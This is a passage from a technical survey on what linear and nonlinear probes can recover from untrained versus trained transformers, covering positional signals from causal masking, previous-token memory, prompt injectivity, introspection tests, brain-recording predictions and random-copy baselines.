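One attention layer with standard random weights is enough to produce the pattern, and training weakens it in the later layers. The pattern nearly disappears when the weights are ten times their usual size. In the network that Chi and colleagues analysed, the same change would raise the standard deviation of the attention scores from 0.09 to about 9. A few tokens would then receive almost all the attention, and neighbouring positions could attend to quite different tokens. Such large weights are unusual in practice, but their effect shows that both accounts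 of position depend on near-uniform attention.

A high adjacency score doesn't guarantee that a probe will succeed, because measuring similarity requires two states and a probe normally receives one. Zuo and colleagues tested this with highly nonlinear four-layer probes. They gave the probes the state, its variance, or its similarity to the state at the last position. All sequences had 32 tokens, so similarity to the last state reflected position. In untrained models, this similarity worked well, while the state gave the worst results. They concluded that untrained models contain relative but not absolute position information.

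This conflicts with the result of Chi and colleagues, but the design of the experiment may explain the difference. To prevent memorisation, Zuo and colleagues trained the probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4. The averages of the test digits point in directions that the probe has never seen, so its failure doesn't prove that the states lack the information. Each sequence also used only five symbols. For s equally frequent symbols with orthogonal vectors of length 1, the average of m tokens has an expected squared length of

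1/s + (1 − 1/s)/m.

With five symbols, this is 0.25 at position 16 and 0.225 at position 32. If all tokens were different, it would halve over the same range.

Repetition thus weakens the signal that the variance account depends on. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a causal transformer without position encodings gives the same output at every position when the sequence repeats a single token. Natural text falls between this case and one in which every token is different. If two tokens drawn at random from a text match 1% of the time, repetition begins to matter at about position 100. Chi and colleagues list their assumption that all tokens are different as a limitation of their theory.

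### The same signals after training

Research on this question began with trained models. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens without position encodings. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 13.10, nearly the same as the 13.05 of a model with learned position vectors. Masked language models, which are trained to fill in missing words and have no causal mask, needed position encodings. Their perplexity was 147 without them and about 4 with them.

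Haviv and colleagues then probed each of the model's 24 layers with a small ReLU network. The probe did no better than chance on the first layer's output, but it could predict position by the fourth layer. By the middle of the model, it did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. Its predictions were most accurate near the beginning of a sequence, which fits the variance theory.

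Position also became easier to decode with depth in the frozen random model, so the same rise in the trained model isn't by itself evidence of learning, despite the paper's title. The comparison with other trained models can't show how much training added. However, Haviv and colleagues showed that the trained model *used* word order. When they shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted, its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11.

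Chi and colleagues also trained a model without position encodings. In its lowest layer, attention remained nearly uniform and the variance still fell with position, but higher layers departed from the theory. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only a causal mask could learn to favour information at the beginning of a sequence but not at arbitrary places, as one would expect if the mask gives a strong signal only for early positions.

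The causal mask also reveals absolute position in trained models that use RoPE, which is supposed to encode only distances between tokens. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) traced the effect in three such models to the number of terms in the softmax, which grows with position, and to the states, which carry position information into the queries and keys. Most of the effect was in the first 25 tokens. It dropped by a factor of about four from the first five positions to the next seven, and by another factor of two after that. At the earliest positions, replacing the start token's embedding removed 40% of the part that came through the states.

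*Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) also gives evidence that the mask is a source of position information. In trained models, certain entries of the state rise or fall steadily with position. Lowering the position numbers of tokens 400 to 600 by 200 hardly changed these entries, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 tokens changed them a lot. A position probe on a trained model may therefore be decoding the length of the visible prefix, even if the model also has position encodings.

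### What uniform attention does to earlier tokens

The averaging that reveals position makes it hard to recover the order of the tokens. After one layer of uniform attention, each token in the prefix has a weight of 1/m in the output at position m. A second layer averages these averages. The token at position j contributes 1/i to the average at each position i from j onwards, so its weight after two layers is

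(1/m)·(1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/m) ≈ ln(m/j)/m.

Early tokens get the most weight because more of the averages include them. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, extended this to any number of layers. After H layers, the weight of token j in the output at position m is approximately ln(m/j)^(H−1) / ((H−1)!·m), so the bias towards early tokens grows with each layer.

Real transformers also have a residual connection, which carries the previous layer's state forward unchanged. The table shows the weights at position 100. Its last column is for two layers that each add half of the old state to half of the average.

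| Token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.71% | 0.68% |
| 99 (previous) | 1% | 0.02% | 0.51% |
| 100 (current) | 1% | 0.01% | 25.5% |

The residual connection preserves the current token but not the previous one, which has the smallest weight of any token in the prefix.

Chowdhury tested the theory on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048-token sequences by measuring how strongly the final state responds to small changes in each input embedding. The measured and predicted responses had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random queries and keys leaves the distribution of each score unchanged. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, also found that causal masking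 and residual connections together can make a model respond strongly to both ends of a sequence and weakly to the middle.

In pretrained Qwen2, the peak at the final token had spread over the last 10–15% of the sequence. Training therefore seems to create the emphasis on recent tokens that many recurrent networks have from the start. But these are measurements of sensitivity, and a probe could still decode a weakly represented token if nothing else interfered with it.

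### Can a probe find the previous token?

For one layer without position encodings, there is an exact limit on any probe, whether linear or not. The attention output at position m is a sum over the visible tokens, and each term depends only on that token, the current token and a total that is the same in any order. Swapping two earlier tokens therefore leaves the state unchanged. This holds even if attention isn't uniform. If the sequence is random and all its tokens differ, the probe can at best identify the m−1 earlier tokens and guess which of them came last, with an accuracy of

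1/(m−1).

That is 100% at position 2, 50% at position 3 and 1% at position 100, with an average of 1.3% over positions 2 to 512. The 1,000-unit random recurrent network in the earlier example recalled even the symbol from ten steps back with 99% accuracy. For numerical inputs, a linear readout of the reservoir in *The Reservoir Attention Network* (2026) recovered values from about 12 steps back almost perfectly.

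A second layer gives previous tokens different weights, because the averages it receives depend on token order. But the difference is too small for a linear readout to use. At position 100, the two-layer weights of tokens 98 and 99 differ by 0.01 percentage points. The combined interference from all tokens in a state of 768 numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, 50 times as large. Random matrices also give a token a different direction on each path through the layers, so a readout can compare several copies of the token, but each copy is subject to this kind of interference.

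Position vectors may offer a way around the limit. The MLP in the first layer combines each token with its position vector nonlinearly, so the same token leaves somewhat different traces at positions 98 and 99. A probe that reads only position 100 could learn to detect the traces left by tokens at position 99. Even if the whole state consisted of such traces, the correct one would stand out by only √(768/100), or 2.8 standard deviations, which is enough to identify about a third of tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. In practice the traces make up only part of the state, so accuracy would be lower. A single linear probe for all positions would have more trouble, because the trace it needs to detect changes with position.

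A linear probe for the previous token should therefore do well at the first few positions of an untrained transformer and poorly later, unless that token can be guessed from neighbouring words in the text. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this prediction directly. The closest experiment is in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), which fitted linear probes to every layer of two trained Llama models to recover the current token, the three before it and the next one. Fitting the same kind of probes to freshly initialized copies would test the prediction if the results were broken down by position.

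The speech experiments by Chrupała and colleagues offer some indirect support, since depth helped phoneme probes on untrained recurrent networks but not on an untrained transformer.

### Injective but not linearly readable

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomly initialized causal transformer almost surely gives different final states to any two different prompts. In principle, the final state therefore determines the entire prompt, including the previous token.

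The proof treats the squared distance between the final states for two prompts as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough (analytic), so is this distance. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, so one choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token or in length, the model can pass on the last token's embedding and position vector. If they differ earlier, an attention head can attend to the first position where they differ. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts exactly the same final state. Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent preserves this property, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six trained models.

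The theorem guarantees that some function recovers the previous token, but not that the function is linear or that a probe could learn it from examples. The state of the single linear unit with feedback weight 0.5 also determined its whole input history, yet a linear probe could barely recover the older inputs. The theorem guarantees only that the states for different answers differ, while a probe also needs them to be far enough apart and arranged in a way it can use.

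It also assumes exact real numbers. A state of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288 bits, while specifying a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 15,600. At this precision, some prompts of that length must share a state, though two prompts that someone actually tries are very unlikely to.

The proof relies on position vectors, and the claim can fail without them. In a model without position encodings or a start token, prompts that repeat one token 10 times and 11 times end in the same state. RoPE doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical value vectors is the same. In a related result, *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that transformers can approximate every function of their input when their states contain position information, but not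 when they have only a causal mask and position information in the attention scores.

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt exactly, but it needs the states at all positions. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same at each later position. Each step recovers the *current* token from the state at its position, using the model's weights and the tokens already found, so the algorithm doesn't test what a single state retains about earlier tokens. They leave efficient recovery of a prompt from the last state alone to future work.

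### Random layers with trained embeddings

Whether attention is near-uniform depends on the inputs as well as the weights. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and the final linear readout of a two-layer transformer with 1,024-dimensional states, leaving all the inner layers random. The table shows its median accuracy in percent on new examples over ten random initializations, with the reservoir setting in the first column.

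| Task | Readout trained | Embeddings trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Associative recall | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |

The random transformer failed at most of these tasks when used as a reservoir. It did best with parentheses, perhaps because an average over the prefix preserves the proportion of opening to closing parentheses, which is often enough to reject an unbalanced sequence.

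Associative recall is the task most relevant to memory for previous tokens. The input is up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers again, and the model must output that marker's value. To do this, it has to link each value to the marker directly before it. In the random model with trained embeddings, Zhong and Andreas found a head in the first layer where each value attended to its own marker. A head in the second layer then used the repeated marker to find the right value. Fully trained transformers solve such tasks in a similar way.

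Embeddings can have this effect because a random head responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. In a model with the dimensions that Chi and colleagues used, the attention scores for random inputs have a standard deviation of 0.09. If training aligns the embeddings with the directions a head responds to strongly, scores can exceed 10, and nearly all the attention can go to a single token. The random layers could already look up a previous token before training, but only for inputs that random embeddings almost never provide.

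This depends on enough directions to choose from. With states of 16 numbers, the same method reached 7.5% on associative recall. The random layers also limit how much the model can store. When Zhong and Andreas had models with states of 128 numbers memorise arbitrary associations, the one with random layers stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter, while the fully trained one stored 2.9.

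## Trained models compared with re-initialized copies

Memory theory predicts how well a probe can recover past inputs from an untrained network, but it has no formula for properties such as sentiment or part of speech. For these, researchers can run the same probe on the trained model and, as a baseline, on copies of it (usually many) with fresh random weights.

### BERT against 100 random copies

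*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. To prevent similar errors with neural networks, the paper proposes a significance test. Let T be the probe's score on the trained model, and run the same probe on B random copies. The p-value is then

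p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The trained model passes the usual 5% threshold if at most four copies do at least as well.

The first two experiments used BERT, a 12-layer transformer trained to fill in missing words. In one, linear probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using each layer's average state over the sentence. There were 1,000 sentences in total. Every layer of the trained model scored far above chance, but none scored significantly above the 100 re-initialized copies, although the gap widened in the later layers. The copies probably do well because an average of random word vectors still contains information about which words occurred, so a probe can learn that "awful" indicates a negative review.

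The second experiment probed for part of speech in 500 sentences. Probe accuracy on the trained model peaked in the middle layers, the only ones where it was significantly higher than on the re-initialized copies. The early and late layers had looked informative only when compared with always guessing the most common tag. According to the paper, these layers do hold information about part of speech, but much of it is already present in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

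The test doesn't correct for the number of layers. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require p to be below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 copies.

A third experiment, on "space and time", covers only space. It used ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160m, a small language model, at the tokens of their names. This time the 100 copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone gave an R² (share of variance explained) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than the random ones, and the paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain.

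To show that its layers add something, a trained model must score higher than the embeddings as well as the re-initialized copies. The random layers damaged the information in the embeddings, so a trained model that merely passed its embeddings through unchanged would score 0.45 and still beat the copies, which scored 0.38.

### Locating a disturbance

Some researchers test whether language models can report on their own internal states by disturbing those states and asking the model what changed. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares such reports with a linear probe. The prompt contains nine numbered sentences. While the model processes it, the researchers add the same vector to the state at every word of one sentence, and they then ask the model which sentence was altered. The probe predicts the answer from the state at the last token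 of the prompt. Chance accuracy is 11.1% for both the model and the probe.

In an experiment on OLMo 3 32B, a model whose training checkpoints are public, a vector four times as long as a typical state was added after the first layer. The probe was 37.2% accurate before the model had any training. After 8.4 billion training tokens, about 0.15% of the first training stage, the probe was 98.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the released base model, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the model's own answers were 89.6% accurate.

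The gap depends heavily on the setting. When Rubin and colleagues disturbed the released model at a later layer, the probe scored 83.1% and the model 37.7%.

A second test used three networks with independently drawn Gaussian weights to find out what the architecture contributes. The networks received only the list of sentences and some unrelated text, with no instructions or question. The probe read states after the end of the list. The table shows its average accuracy in percent for each length of the added vector, relative to that of a typical state.

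| Relative length | Right after the list | 64 tokens later | 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no disturbance) | 11.5 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 21.9 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 23.5 | 21.5 |

Attention carries the signal to later states. When Rubin and colleagues blocked all attention from later tokens to the disturbed sentence, the effect on those states disappeared completely. The added vector points in a new random direction each time, so any effect proportional to it averages out and gives a linear probe nothing consistent to detect. The signal that the probe reads must therefore come from nonlinear steps. Layer normalization is a likely candidate, because rescaling a state that contains a large added vector shrinks everything else in it. This would also explain why a vector of ordinary length has almost no detectable effect.

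The result for randomly initialized models requires a strong disturbance, and Rubin and colleagues tested only one way of drawing the weights. It may also depend on the sentences' number labels. Probes they had already fitted scored 20.6–28.9% on new numbered sentences but 11.1–12.2% without the labels, although removing the labels also shortens the text.

On the same test, with a relative length of 4, the pretrained model's probe scored 53.0% right after the list, about twice the random networks' score, but 14.8% after 256 tokens, below theirs. Taken alone, the first score would suggest that training strengthened the trace, and the second that training erased it. Rubin and colleagues draw no conclusion from this comparison because the pretrained model's probe scored about 14% even without a disturbance, and they could not explain why.

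In random networks, a trace of the disturbance can reach later tokens even though the networks have not learned to monitor their internal states. This matters for claims about introspection, because a model that names the right sentence may have learned only to read that trace.

### Predicting brain recordings

Neuroscientists compare language models with the brain using a method similar to probing. They fit a linear readout from a model's states to the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text, then test how well it predicts new recordings. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that readouts from untrained transformers predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and took this as a sign that the architecture itself makes computations more brain-like.

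Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a simpler explanation for why untrained GPT2-XL can predict brain activity. In the main dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The length of a sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model could predict in one experiment and 100% in the other.

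A random network can encode both the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's place in a passage. Its MLPs push the states of all tokens towards a common direction. Feghhi and colleagues represented a sentence by the sum of its token states, so the sum's component in that direction grows with the number of words. Information about the sentence's place comes from the position vectors, which are similar for sentences at the same point in different passages.

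For the trained model, the same two features accounted for only 39% and 61%. Adding static word vectors, which ignore context, raised these figures to 81% and 90%. Most of what training added was therefore information about individual words.

In a follow-up on three datasets, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found that position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted in each dataset. It also tested a model that contains no language and gives neighbouring moments similar vectors and separate passages unrelated ones. When the researchers divided the recordings into training and test data at random, this model matched or beat trained GPT2-XL, because brain activity changes slowly and most test points had close neighbours in the training data. When they held out whole passages, it scored zero.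 Ordinary probe scores can be inflated in the same way if training and test states come from one text, since neighbouring states in an untrained transformer are very similar.

In an open review of the preprint (*Open reviews*, 2025), the neuroscientist Nastase agreed that the methodological criticism was correct but argued that the datasets were small and unusual, the choice of brain regions was narrow, and many other studies had already held out continuous stretches of data. The published version limits its conclusions to the three datasets.

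AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, argue that architecture plays a larger role. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained models when whole topics were held out. Untrained networks that combined information across tokens did better than those that used only the last token, and the paper attributes the untrained models' score to this integration of context. However, averaging the token vectors also worked better than using the last token, and such an average reveals length. The result is therefore equally consistent with the explanation by length and position.

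In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested how well models of many sizes predict reading times and brain scans, using regressions that already included position or length. Larger untrained models predicted better than smaller ones, and the advantage of trained over untrained models shrank with size, falling to zero on three of the five datasets. Lin and colleagues explain this in terms of reservoir computing, where a wider random state contains more traces of recent words that the regression can use.

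There are two reasons to be cautious about Lin and colleagues' results. On one of the brain datasets, they split the data as Schrimpf and colleagues did, which may raise the scores of states that drift slowly. They also subtracted one score from another, which can't show whether the trained and untrained states predict the same part of the signal. Feghhi and colleagues avoided this second problem by fitting the model's states and the simple features together.

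Untrained models don't always score well. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared nine language models with brain responses to natural speech and found that the untrained versions predicted brain activity very poorly.

### What a random copy measures

Researchers probe a re-initialized copy of a trained model to estimate what a probe can extract from the architecture and the input without learned weights. The estimate can vary for the same architecture, depending on how they build the copy and fit the probe.

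The information a random network retains depends on the scale of its weights and inputs. If training has changed either scale, a copy re-initialized in the standard way differs from the trained model in scale as well as in what the model learned.

The choice of probe can change the baseline even more. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) compared a linear probe, a small neural network probe and prompting as ways to read part of speech from GPT-2. Prompting leaves the model's weights fixed and learns vectors to place before the input, so that the model itself outputs the tag. The study also included a control task that gave each distinct word an arbitrary tag. The table shows accuracy in percent.

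| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, random copy | Arbitrary tags, trained | Arbitrary tags, random copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

On the random copy, both ordinary probes learned real tags only slightly better than arbitrary ones, so they were evidently memorising a tag for each word.

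Even so, 47.9% is low. In Zhang and Bowman's data, tagging each word with its most frequent tag was about 90% accurate, and a probe should be able to identify the current word from a random transformer's states. Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data, which may have been too little for a random model, where different words have unrelated vectors. If so, the low baseline exaggerates the trained model's advantage. More probe data can narrow the gap considerably, as it did for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

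A random copy can also score above the trained model, as Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs did at identifying neighbouring words. The p-value formula would then give a value near 1. The trained model may still have learned a great deal by discarding exact words and keeping what its task requires, so a high p-value does not show that training achieved nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several baselines besides full re-initialization. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe beats chance. Keeping the embeddings and randomizing the layers isolates what the layers contribute. The paper also suggests rotating the states at random, but a ridge probe scores the same before and after a rotation because its weights can rotate too. This baseline can therefore test claims about individual units but not about what a linear probe can decode.

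### A procedure for testing memory

Measuring how training has changed a sequence model's memory requires accuracy at many lags rather than a single score. The following steps would provide it.

1. Draw at least 20 copies from the distribution that supplied the trained model's own initial weights. Make a second set by shuffling the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the scale of the weights but destroys their arrangement.
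2. For each lag from 0 to about 20, fit a probe for the token at that lag, on the trained model and on every copy. Use the same layer and number of units, tune the penalty separately for each network, and test on documents that the probe has not seen.
3. Fit the same probes to the current token alone. Their accuracy shows how well one can guess earlier tokens from ordinary word patterns, without any memory.
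4. Repeat everything with 10% and 1% of the probe's training data.
5. Run the same comparison for the property of interest, such as part of speech, and plot all the curves with the spread across copies.
6. Intervene on the trained model to test whether it uses the information.

With 20 re-initialized copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is enough for one comparison chosen in advance but not for a search over many lags and layers. The size and shape of the differences are more informative than the p-value.

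| Trained model compared with the copies | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same curves at all lags and data sizes | No evidence that training changed this information |
| Higher only when the probe has little data | Training made the information easier to read |
| Lower for exact tokens, higher for the property | Training replaced some raw history with a more useful summary |
| Higher at long lags, even with plenty of data | Training probably extended the usable memory |

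The copies' curves can also help identify findings that can be explained without training. If a random copy retains the last five tokens, a probe may be able to decode any property that depends on those tokens in a simple way. Giving a probe the five tokens directly would show which properties it can decode from them alone.

For the last step, one can remove the direction the probe relies on from the state and measure how much worse the model does at its task, compared with removing a random direction of the same variance. Li and colleagues instead removed the attention heads most important for a linguistic property and measured the effect on GPT-2's language modelling.

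Interventions can also fail to detect that a network uses a unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which a network copies an input bit into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still holds the input bit. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the network uses A. Interventions should therefore insert wrong values as well as delete correct ones.

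### Objections to random baselines

One objection is that nobody believes a trained language model is equivalent to a random one, so rejecting that hypothesis proves little. This is a fair criticism of relying on the p-value alone, since with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. It applies less to the size of the difference, which shows how much of a score is due to training. Rejection is also not guaranteed, since the test did not reject the hypothesis for sentiment in BERT.

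Others may object that the baseline penalises a model for information its architecture supplies without training. A trained model can rely on such information as much as on anything it has learned. The released OLMo model located the disturbed sentence with 89.6% accuracy, although random networks also carry traces of its location. When a probe scores high on a random network, decoding the same information from the trained model is no evidence of learning, but the model may still use it. Interventions are needed to test whether it does.

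Li and colleagues suggest that a better probing method could make random baselines unnecessary. On the random copy, prompting scored barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, and it did best on the trained model. But it also learned 74.5% of the arbitrary tags on the trained model, so it can learn associations that were not already in the model. Its low score on the random copy may only mean that prompts are hard to train through random layers, though Li and colleagues leave the reason open.

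Cost is a minor obstacle by comparison. The copies need no training, only enough computation to run the probe's texts through each of them.
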